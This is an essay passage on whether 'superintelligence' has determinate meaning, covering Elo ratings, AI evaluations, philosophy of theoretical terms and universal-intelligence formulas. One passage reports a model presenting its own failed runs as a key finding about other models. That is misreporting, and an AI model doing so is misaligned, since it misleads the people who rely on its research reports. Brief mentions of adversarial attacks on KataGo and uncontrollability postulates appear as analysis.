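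Suppose the human chess champion is rated 2800 and a program is rated 3200. The program should score about 91 points in 100 games against the champion. If a second program scores about 91 points in 100 games against the first, its rating should be about 3600, and the formula predicts that it would score about 99 points in 100 games against the champion. No human played in the match between the programs, and spectators only had to recognize checkmate, even if they understood none of the moves.

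"This program plays chess better than any human" has determinate content, and so does "this program plays better than that one" when both are far better than any human. But it makes no sense to say that a player rated 3600 is twice as good as one rated 1800, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every predicted result unchanged.

The method also needs a game with a defined winner, and diplomacy and bringing up children don't have one. Even in a game, a single rating can hide a cycle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A by the same margin, all three end up with equal ratings, and the formula wrongly predicts an even contest between any two of them.

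KataGo plays Go better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat it by luring it into blunders, but human amateurs could beat the new program. How these players rank therefore depends on which opponents count. A further question is whether ratings in many different games would add up to one general ability.

### A proof that nobody can test by running it

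In October 2026 an AI solved a problem that specialists had been unable to solve for 27 years. The problem concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no method can do fundamentally better, because there is a fixed number c greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

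OpenAI's model refuted this hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the algorithm's running time is governed by 2 raised to a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). As n grows, log log n/√(log n) shrinks toward zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any constant c > 0. OpenAI also produced a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic, a rival developer, released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

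Lean can't check whether a statement is the one people care about, so someone has to read it. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement correctly expressed the intended result. He also calculated that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Since nobody will ever see the algorithm's advantage by running it, people can know that the machine succeeded only by checking the proof.

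Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that addressed 372 major open problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it had tried. That low rate doesn't count against the AI's superiority if people had failed at all of those problems, but it shows that an AI can be better than human mathematicians without being able to solve every problem they can pose.

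### When the answer key is wrong

Most scientific work has no equivalent of Lean, but people can still compare answers. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They converted the answers to numbers or short sequences that nobody was likely to guess. With access to the web and programming tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right.

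At first the graders thought that Astra had made several more mistakes. When they consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right. The experts did not need to be better at physics than Astra to see this, because they knew from the disagreement where to look. This method fails if an expert and a machine make the same mistake, because nobody then has a reason to look again. Grading only the final number also does not show whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

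Even here, grading involved some judgment. The problem that Astra failed required working backward from a curve to an equation that would produce it, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the question's wording. Two other questions did not fully specify their conventions, so the graders accepted more than one answer.

The physicists also warn that calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question worth asking. In their experience, AI agents have poor taste in problems and dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They could not quantify this, and they describe physicists' own sense of what is interesting as shared but "far from a consensus".

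### Work without an answer key

The research group Epoch AI has tried to assess this harder-to-check work by giving AI models tasks from its own office. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the work against lists of what they would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of these expectations on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

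Epoch has also tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its work tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Some of the failures were mistakes that any competent researcher would call errors. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. By contrast, Epoch's staff thought another model's chart was cluttered and preferred their own designer's simpler version, but a reader who wanted more detail might have disagreed.

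Researchers can sometimes make open-ended work measurable. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method that would match the gains from a method human researchers had recently published, which the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of those gains. A model that achieved 150% would have beaten the published method on this measure, whether or not anyone found its idea elegant.

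Epoch's office tasks could not show in this way that a machine had surpassed people. A score of 100% means only that a model does the tasks well enough to take them over, so a model far better than Epoch's staff would get the same score as one that just matched them. Epoch could instead ask judges to compare work by people and machines without knowing which was which, and count each preference as a win. The Elo formula would then apply, but the ratings would measure those judges' preferences.

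If designers, editors and ordinary readers all preferred the machine's charts, the claim that it was better than human designers would be nearly as secure as the claim that machines are better than people at chess. If the designers preferred the charts made by people and the readers preferred the machine's, further comparisons would only confirm the disagreement. Whether the machine was better would then depend on whose judgment was used, and anyone claiming that it was would have to say whose they meant.

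## How does a word for something not yet observed get its meaning?

Children learn the word "dog" by hearing it when a dog is around. Nobody can teach "superintelligent" this way, because no machine clearly qualifies. Biologists once had a similar difficulty with "gene", which the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced in 1909, more than 40 years before anyone worked out the structure of DNA. Philosophers call such a word a theoretical term, because a theory introduces it for something that nobody can directly observe. They have several accounts of how theoretical terms get their meaning, and "superintelligent" has a more definite meaning on some of them than on others.

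### Defining a word by a test

The operationalist P. W. Bridgman had a practical reason to care about definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke. He had to invent new ways of measuring pressure before he could say how high his pressures were.

Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". He therefore held that measuring a table with a rod and timing a beam of light to the moon involve two concepts, which strictly need two names. Scientists could keep using "length" for both as long as the methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he considered this only a practical convenience.

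Suppose one laboratory calls a system superintelligent if it beats every physicist at 1,000 unpublished problems, and another does so if it runs companies better than any experienced manager. By Bridgman's rule, they have defined two concepts. If the problems leak and the first laboratory writes new ones, it has defined a third concept, and forecasts about the old test don't carry over to it. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this rule would multiply concepts endlessly, when scientists are trying to describe nature with few of them.

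Another objection is that if a test is the meaning of a word, nobody can ask whether the test is any good. TheoPhysEval's graders did ask this about their answer key, and they corrected it. The first key could not have contained errors if "correct" had meant "matches the first key".

Bridgman later admitted that his slogan went too far. But he also warned that because the number line goes on forever, people assume that any quantity they have put numbers on does too. Alexandr Wang's "1000x smarter" is open to that complaint. Psychologists used Bridgman's idea more modestly. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, measured their hunger by the time since their last meal, without denying that hunger is a feeling. He needed an indicator he could control in an experiment, and he could have replaced it with a better one and still been studying hunger.

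### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing described the best-known test for machine intelligence in 1950. In his original game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the questioner. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

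Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would play the imitation game badly. So he regarded success in the game as enough to show thinking, but not as necessary for it. An operational definition of thinking would make success both, so the game isn't one. Many readers have taken it for one, and Turing gave them some reason to by calling the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and offering the game in its place.

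Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, agrees that Turing wanted to change how people use the word "intelligence", but sees the game as a step toward a theory that would explain thinking in computational terms. James Moor argued in 1976 that success in the game would be good evidence of thinking rather than a definition of it. In 1981 Ned Block described an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next line. The machine would succeed in the game, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence. Readers who agree with him must mean more by "intelligence" than success in the game.

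Turing's imitation game would be a poor test for superintelligence, because a player wins by resembling a person. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since quick and perfect answers would reveal that it was a machine.

### When two tests disagree

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, at first hoped to give every theoretical term an explicit definition. He had abandoned that goal by the time of his paper of 1936–37, as the encyclopedia article *Theories and Theoretical Terms* recounts. One difficulty was with things that nobody tests. Consider this definition:

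A system is superintelligent if and only if: if it takes test T, it gets result R.

In the logic Carnap was using, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. If "superintelligent" is defined as "if it takes the test, it passes", a garden shed that never takes the test would count as superintelligent. Carnap's own example was a wooden match that burned up before anyone put it in water, which would count as soluble.

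His solution was to move the test to the front. "If a system takes test T, then it is superintelligent if and only if it gets result R." Carnap called this a reduction sentence. It leaves the word undefined for sheds and anything else that never takes the test, and people can add further sentences later to cover more cases. The two laboratories could write:

1. If a system takes the physics test, it is superintelligent if and only if it beats every physicist.
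2. If a system takes the management test, it is superintelligent if and only if it beats every manager.

Together, the two sentences imply that any system that takes both tests beats every physicist if and only if it beats every manager. Neither sentence implies this alone, and either one alone could pass as a harmless decision about how to use a word. But the combined result doesn't contain the word "superintelligent". It is a prediction about machines, and it could easily be false. If a system beats every physicist but bankrupts the company, it is superintelligent by sentence 1 and not by sentence 2, so at least one of the sentences must be rejected.

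This is roughly what happened to "AGI". Anyone who accepted several of its rival definitions at once was relying on a prediction that they would apply to the same systems, and that prediction was wrong.

People who find that their tests disagree can drop one, or replace the word with narrower terms such as "superintelligent at physics". They can also treat the tests as fallible evidence of a single property that neither test defines. For example, mercury and air thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water disagree slightly in between. Physicists still took both to measure one temperature, because a theory of heat explained the mercury thermometer's error. There is no comparable theory for deciding which of the two laboratories has the better test.

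### A short theory of superintelligence

Perhaps, then, a theoretical term gets its meaning from the theory as a whole, and tests are only ways of applying the term. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 how this could work. Carnap developed the idea, and the American philosopher David Lewis turned it into a method of definition.

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) introduces the method with a detective story. A detective tells everyone gathered in the drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a bomb in the attic, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names, but they understand them by the end, because X is whoever did what the detective says X did.

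A theory of superintelligence can introduce its word in the same way. Here is a short one, made up of claims that people often make:

1. A system with superintelligence would outperform the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, and would do so because of its superintelligence.
2. It would design AI systems better than human engineers can.
3. People could not keep control of it.
4. No human being has it.

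These postulates describe what a system with the property would do, so they could be true before anyone builds one. Someone who forecasts that superintelligence will exist by 2030 also claims that some machine will have the property by then.

Let s stand for superintelligence and T(s) for the four postulates together. Ramsey's step is to replace the new word with a variable and claim only that something fits:

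∃x T(x)

In English, there is some property such that a system with it would outperform the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work because of it, would design better AI systems than engineers can, and so on. This is the Ramsey sentence. The Carnap sentence says how to use the word if the Ramsey sentence is true:

∃x T(x) → T(s)

Rudolf Carnap's lecture "Theoretical Concepts in Science" uses the Ramsey sentence to separate what is true by definition in a theory from what is a claim about the world. For a theory of superintelligence, the Ramsey sentence is the claim that some property fits the theory's description. A second sentence, true by definition, is that if any property fits the description, superintelligence is such a property. Together, the two sentences are logically equivalent to the original theory.

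*How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis 1970) explains that the Ramsey sentence and the full theory imply exactly the same sentences among those that don't contain the new word. So a critic who thinks "superintelligence" is meaningless can make the same predictions without it. The postulates also avoid Steven Pinker's complaint that "smarter than humans" leaves "smarter" unexplained, because they don't use the word "smarter".

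The postulates rely on other words, such as "best human experts", "mental work" and "keep control". Lewis allowed such words to be any that people understood before the theory was introduced, whether or not they describe observations, but he required them to have fixed meanings. The meanings of these words aren't quite fixed. His method can't supply missing parameters, and any vagueness in the old words passes into the new one.

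### None, one or several

Lewis went further than Carnap and defined the new word outright. Superintelligence is the one property that fits the theory:

s = the x such that T(x)

If exactly one property fits the description, the word names that property. Lewis gives the example of biologists who define a hormone as whatever substance certain cells secrete that controls certain reactions. Chemists later discover that only one substance, with a known formula, does this. It follows from the definition and the discovery that this substance is the hormone, so the chemists don't need to decide whether to call it that. Researchers could one day discover in the same way that some feature of a network's internal workings is superintelligence.

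If nothing fits, the word names nothing and the theory is false, as happened with "phlogiston". Lewis compares such words to "the moon of Venus", which is meaningful even though Venus has no moon.

Theories are usually slightly wrong. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, his story is strictly true of nobody, but it would be silly to conclude that Y doesn't exist. Lewis held that a name refers to whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, provided it comes near enough. One way to allow for mistakes is to require only that most of the postulates hold, which here means any three of the four.

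Counting how many postulates a system satisfies works badly for superintelligence. Suppose a system designs excellent AI systems, can't be controlled by people, and has a property no human being has, but is hopeless at law, medicine and most other work. It satisfies three of the four postulates, but few people would call it superintelligent. Many people would apply the word to a second system that also has the nonhuman property, outperforms the experts at nearly everything and designs better AI, but obeys every instruction to shut down. It satisfies three postulates too. Lewis allowed for this by letting a theory treat some of its claims as essential. But someone still has to choose the essential claims, and in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) says the main puzzle about such definitions is that "nothing seems to decide" which assumptions belong in them.

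The choice matters most for postulate 3. If that postulate is essential, a developer who says "our superintelligent system is safe because we can always control it" contradicts herself, but if it is only a common belief about superintelligence, she may be right. People who argue about whether superintelligence can be safe may have made this choice differently without noticing.

They also have no official statement of the theory to consult. Lewis's *Naming the Colours* (1997) discusses the same problem for theories that people hold without having written them down, such as our everyday beliefs about color. He thought that such theories "run a risk of semantic indecision", but that the risk is harmless within limits. This is easy to accept for color, because people sort red things from green things every day and mostly agree, but nobody has practiced sorting superintelligent machines from other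 machines.

The remaining possibility is that several properties fit the four postulates equally well. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence, each of which could satisfy them: a mind like ours that runs much faster, a large number of lesser minds working together, and a mind that is better than ours in quality. On Lewis's view in the 1970s, the word would then name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. Later, in *Reduction of Mind*, he was inclined to say that such a word is ambiguous instead. The later view seems better here, since it would be odd if superintelligence didn't exist just because there was more than one way to have it.

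Carnap was more willing to leave the matter open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) sets out a formal version of his view, on which a sentence is true if it is true on every interpretation that fits the theory, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. If each of Bostrom's three properties is an interpretation of "superintelligent" that fits the theory, then "a pocket calculator is superintelligent" is false, because a calculator has none of them. The same claim about a machine with only the first property would be indeterminate, however much people knew about the machine.

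### Newman's objection

A Ramsey sentence states only that something fits the theory's description. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman noticed that such a claim can be almost empty. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell, who had argued that physics reveals only the structure of the unobserved world, meaning how its parts are related and not what they are like in themselves.

Suppose someone tells us that some relation links a cup to a spoon and the spoon to a lamp, but not the cup to the lamp. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, this must be true, because "cup and spoon, spoon and lamp" is such a list. We learn only that there are enough objects to make the list. Philosophers later applied this objection to Ramsey sentences. If the variables can stand for any collection of things, a Ramsey sentence amounts to little more than the claim that the theory's observable predictions are true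 and that the world contains enough things.

The claim that a chess program, a translation program and a program for predicting protein shapes have "something in common" is trivial in this way, since all three are on this list. Postulate 1 requires a system to outperform people *because* of its superintelligence. Being on a list doesn't help a program win at chess, so the postulate rules out properties that consist only in belonging to some list.

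Hilary Putnam pressed the objection further by asking what gives "because" its meaning. He argued that if words mean only whatever makes our theories true, we can reassign the meanings of all of them at once, including "because", and any consistent theory that fits the observations will be true on some reassignment. Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* that some properties, the natural ones, mark real similarities between things, and that words refer to natural properties where possible. Mass and electric charge are natural, because everything with a given charge is alike in that respect. His example of an unnatural property, in *Reduction of Mind*, is being a club or a tub or a pub. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes arguments like Putnam's as a severe problem for Lewis's definitions unless he limits them in some such way.

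This reply makes the meaning of "superintelligence" depend partly on whether any reasonably natural property lies behind skill at many different kinds of mental work, which nobody has settled. If there is no such property, nothing fits postulate 1. People could then delete the part after "and", and use "superintelligent" as shorthand for "outperforms the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work". This definition needs no hidden property and is close to the one I. J. Good proposed in 1965. But the word would then no longer explain why a machine beat the lawyers, for example, because it would only describe how well the machine performs.

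### Pointing at a sample

Saul Kripke and Putnam thought that many words don't get their meaning from descriptions. On Kripke's account, someone gives a thing its name, and other people pick up the name from earlier speakers, in a chain that leads back to the thing. Most people's beliefs about Aristotle could be false and still be about him.

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) applied a similar idea to words for kinds of stuff. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical formula, abbreviated as XYZ. Putnam held that this liquid isn't water, and wasn't in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the difference. On his view, people on Earth had pointed at samples, and "water" meant whatever was the same stuff as those samples. This account explains how scientists can be badly wrong about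 something and still be talking about it, which is hard to explain if a theory defines its own terms.

The causal theory of reference is much less help with a machine that doesn't exist, because nobody can point at the machine and it has no effects that could start a causal chain between it and the word. Kripke allowed people to fix a name's reference with a description, as astronomers could have done with "Neptune" before anyone saw the planet, but Neptune already existed and its gravity was affecting Uranus's orbit.

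People might instead point at today's AI systems and say that superintelligence is whatever makes these good at so many tasks, only far more of it. But each of these systems belongs to several kinds, such as language model, software and commercial product, and pointing doesn't show which kind matters. A future machine that worked differently might not count, however capable it was. President Trump's order uses "super intelligence" as a name for existing machines. If that usage catches on, the term would, on a causal account, refer to the kind of thing those machines are, which need not be superhuman.

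Human genius may be a better sample. Someone could point to Albert Einstein and John von Neumann and say, "whatever they had more of than the rest of us, but a great deal more". Words for quantities can apply to amounts far beyond any sample. People understood what it would mean for something to be hotter than any fire they had seen, because temperature comes in degrees and they had felt some of them. This kind of definition works for intelligence only if Einstein and von Neumann had more of the same thing, rather than being brilliant for different reasons, and if a machine could have it too.

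The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a purely causal account won't work for theoretical terms and that mixed accounts are preferable. In Stathis Psillos's mixed account, a term refers to whatever fits a core description of what the thing causes. On this account, what "superintelligence" refers to depends on the postulates, and we still have to decide which of them belong in the core description.

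### "Mass" before relativity

Sometimes a word turns out to have been standing for two things all along. Isaac Newton's followers believed that an object's mass stays the same however fast it moves. They also believed that its momentum equals its mass multiplied by its velocity. Albert Einstein's theory of relativity implies that no single quantity does both. Proper mass stays the same at every speed. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum when multiplied by velocity, but it grows as the object speeds up:

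relativistic mass = proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so an object with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. For a ball thrown at 30 meters per second, the two masses differ by about five parts in a thousand trillion.

Hartry Field, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), argued that there is no fact of the matter about which of the two quantities Newton's followers meant by "mass". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that their word "partially refers" to both. On this view, a sentence containing the word is true if it is true of both quantities and false if it is false of both. "The fast object's mass is more than half a kilogram" was therefore true when a Newtonian said it, while "its mass is exactly 1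 kilogram" was neither true nor false.

This resembles the formal version of Carnap's view, but Carnap considered a true theory that several things fit, whereas nothing fits Newton's theory exactly and two quantities come about equally close. Newton's theory is probably the more realistic model for "superintelligent", since some of what people now believe about superintelligence is likely to be wrong. The word might partially refer both to the ability to do a very wide range of work better than people and to the ability to learn new work from less experience than people need. A machine with both abilities would be superintelligent, and a machine with neither would not. If a machine had only one, the claim that it was superintelligent would have no truth value until speakers settled on a narrower use of the word, as most physicists have since done by reserving "mass" for proper mass.

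Newton's followers could not have known that they needed two words, because the two quantities agreed in every measurement they could make. For "AGI", range and efficiency of learning already diverge in today's language models, which is why Agüera y Arcas and Bach judge those models differently.

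## Is there one thing called intelligence that a machine could have more of?

If one system can handle a wider range of tasks than another but learn new ones less efficiently, "more intelligent" may not refer to any single quantity. Some critics conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine more intelligent than people.

### The objection to a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly criticizes technical people for picturing intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with small animals at the low end and geniuses at the high end. That picture makes it easy to imagine a machine further up the scale, but nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet it is much less capable in other ways. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many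 dimensions, but he doubts that any one machine will do everything better, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, objects to the word "general". He said on a podcast in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialized and that its generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

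LeCun and three colleagues then set out the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better. Hassabis and Elon Musk had answered that a brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that in practice people can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

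This dispute has little bearing on superintelligence. If people are specialists with many blind spots, surpassing them should be easier. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new goal for the field, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. That goal makes sense only if machines and people can be meaningfully compared.

They also argue that a specialist will beat a generalist that spreads the same energy over many tasks. That seems right, but a machine can use much more energy than a person. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data center uses millions of times as much.

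The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case against the single scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and very badly in others. To give it one score, someone has to sort the goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. They write that one way of doing this might give a system a score of 3.56, but another way, about as plausible, will always give a very different score.

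Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. Image-recognition programs identify objects under a huge range of conditions, but they can mislabel a picture after changes that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people fall for optical illusions and nobody thinks this shows a lack of intelligence. But anyone who believes in a single scale of intelligence may take one mislabeled picture as proof that the program is far below us.

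They want to drop the whole sequence from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. But they also predict that people will probably keep an advantage at some things as long as brains and machines work differently, which makes a machine that "can outperform us in virtually all intellectual tasks" unlikely. That prediction could turn out to be false, so its description of the machine has content, even though it doesn't mention a scale of intelligence.

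Another complaint is that "superintelligence" is just a name for ordinary intelligence with better equipment. People who describe it talk about faster processing, more memory and the ability to run many copies, none of which is a new kind of thinking.

Many future machines may only do what people do, faster, but that doesn't make claims about them empty. I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom defined their terms by what a system achieves, whatever its methods, and speed is one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A machine that did a century of a laboratory's work in a month would have outperformed the laboratory, even if it used only methods the staff would recognize. The objection that a machine is only faster is stronger against people who expect machines to have thoughts that no human could ever follow, since greater speed is no evidence of that.

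### Three systems and five domains

Suppose examiners test three systems in five domains and mark each out of 100.

| Domain | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 60 | 97 |
| Programming | 90 | 65 | 93 |
| Law | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| Negotiation | 40 | 80 | 85 |
| Management | 35 | 70 | 75 |

If every domain counts equally, B beats A by 70 to 64. If mathematics counts for 40%, programming for 30% and the others for 10% each, A beats B by 78.5 to 66. "A is more intelligent than B" is therefore incomplete until the weights are specified, and further testing won't supply them.

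C beats A in every domain. Call the five weights w₁ to w₅. They can't be negative, and they add up to 1. C's overall lead over A is:

2w₁ + 3w₂ + 20w₃ + 45w₄ + 40w₅

C leads A by at least 2 points on any weighting, and by exactly 2 when only mathematics counts. So "C is more intelligent than A" is true without the speaker having to choose a weighting. C also beats B by at least 5 points in every domain, so if B's marks are those of the best human experts, C is superhuman on any weighting too.

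*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball to make this point against Kelly. Playing center field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is better than the post's author at all of them, and is therefore better at playing center field.

The comparison also doesn't depend on how examiners mark each domain. If they marked law more generously, the totals would change, but C would still come first in law. Because the comparison uses only who is better in each domain, it doesn't show how *much* better C is. "Greatly exceeds" requires a margin for each domain, such as scoring 91 points in 100 games against the chess champion.

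Definitions of superintelligence usually require a machine to outperform humans in "virtually all" domains, so it can still trail them in a few. Suppose a machine leads the best humans by 10 points in 99 domains and trails them by 30 in one. If that one domain has a fraction w of the total weight, the machine's overall lead is 10(1 − w) − 30w, or 10 − 40w. Anyone who denies that the machine is ahead overall therefore has to give one domain in a hundred at least a quarter of the total weight, and few people would call that reasonable.

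### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers found another way to do without a single scale. He restated the argument for an intelligence explosion with two capacities in place of intelligence:

- **G** amplifies itself. A system with more of it is better, at least in proportion, at creating systems that have it. Programming ability is a candidate.
- **H** is something people care about, such as the ability to do science. A large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

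If people can create a system with more G than they have, that system can create one with still more, and so on. G grows explosively and H increases with it, unless something intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop.

This depends on the gains holding up. If each generation is 10% better at programming than the one before, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as good as the original. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he expects the gains to hold up fairly well.

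"10% better" also needs a scale with a zero and a unit, which Alexandr Wang's "1000x smarter" lacked. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He answers that the measure has to fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence. Programming allows a firmer answer, because the time a system takes to write a given program has a zero and a unit. If one machine takes a day and another takes a year, rescaling the measure doesn't remove that difference.

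The link between G and H is less certain, and Chalmers calls it a substantive open question. The physicists who tested GPT-6 Astra found that AI agents could do expert calculations but had poor taste in problems, so abilities that usually occur together in physicists can occur separately in machines. Chalmers points out that the link needs to hold only for some type of system that people can build. G could also correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H, just as a brilliant programmer who can't negotiate might still write a program that can.

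The restated argument works without a single scale, but it proves less than the original seemed to. A machine whose programming ability exploded, and whose chemistry improved with it, would not thereby exceed people in virtually all domains. Anyone who expects it to must argue separately that programming ability is linked to ability in law, in diplomacy and in every other domain. This is more work, but people can check each link on its own.

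### Averaging over every environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to settle the weights once and for all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence informally as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. They then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could describe a program or a person pressing keys.
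- **μ** is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards. In one example the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, it should always guess one.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
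- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's intelligence, the sum of its weighted rewards.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. A more complicated formula gives the same four numbers followed by 58, but Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should bet on 10.

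*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason for doubt is that simple environments aren't always the ones that matter. An agent's ability to run a hospital would hardly affect its score, because describing a hospital would take a very long program.

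The formula does give sensible answers in some easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, since no program can find K for every environment, but the scores are still determinate, like the answer to whether a given program ever stops.

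The more serious problem is the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter argue that this choice hardly affects K, because any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of only 20 bits can change that weight about a millionfold.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how heavily an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine, and described an environment where AIXI's first action brings no reward ever and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. A different reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most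 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" proves that for any program, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. The paper calls intelligence as measured by Legg and Hutter's formula "entirely subjective".

These reference machines are contrived. One proposal for excluding them is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine each be able to imitate the other with a short program. But Leike and Hutter note that someone then has to choose the standard machine. The formula therefore has the same gap as the table of five domains. Every agent has a definite score once someone names a reference machine, but the mathematics doesn't determine which machine to name.

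Another of their theorems limits what C's victory shows. Across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because whenever two agents would act differently in the same situation, some environment rewards one action and punishes the other. C can therefore be ahead in every domain only if the list of domains is limited. Nobody would list an environment that gives full marks for nonsense, and Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" excludes it. But people could disagree about less obvious cases, or split law into drafting contracts and questioning witnesses and find that C is behind at one of them.

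### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

Majumdar's definition of AGI includes the weights, in the form of a mix of tasks. To count as AGI, a system has to meet nine requirements, including breadth, learning new tasks, and coping with small changes to a task.

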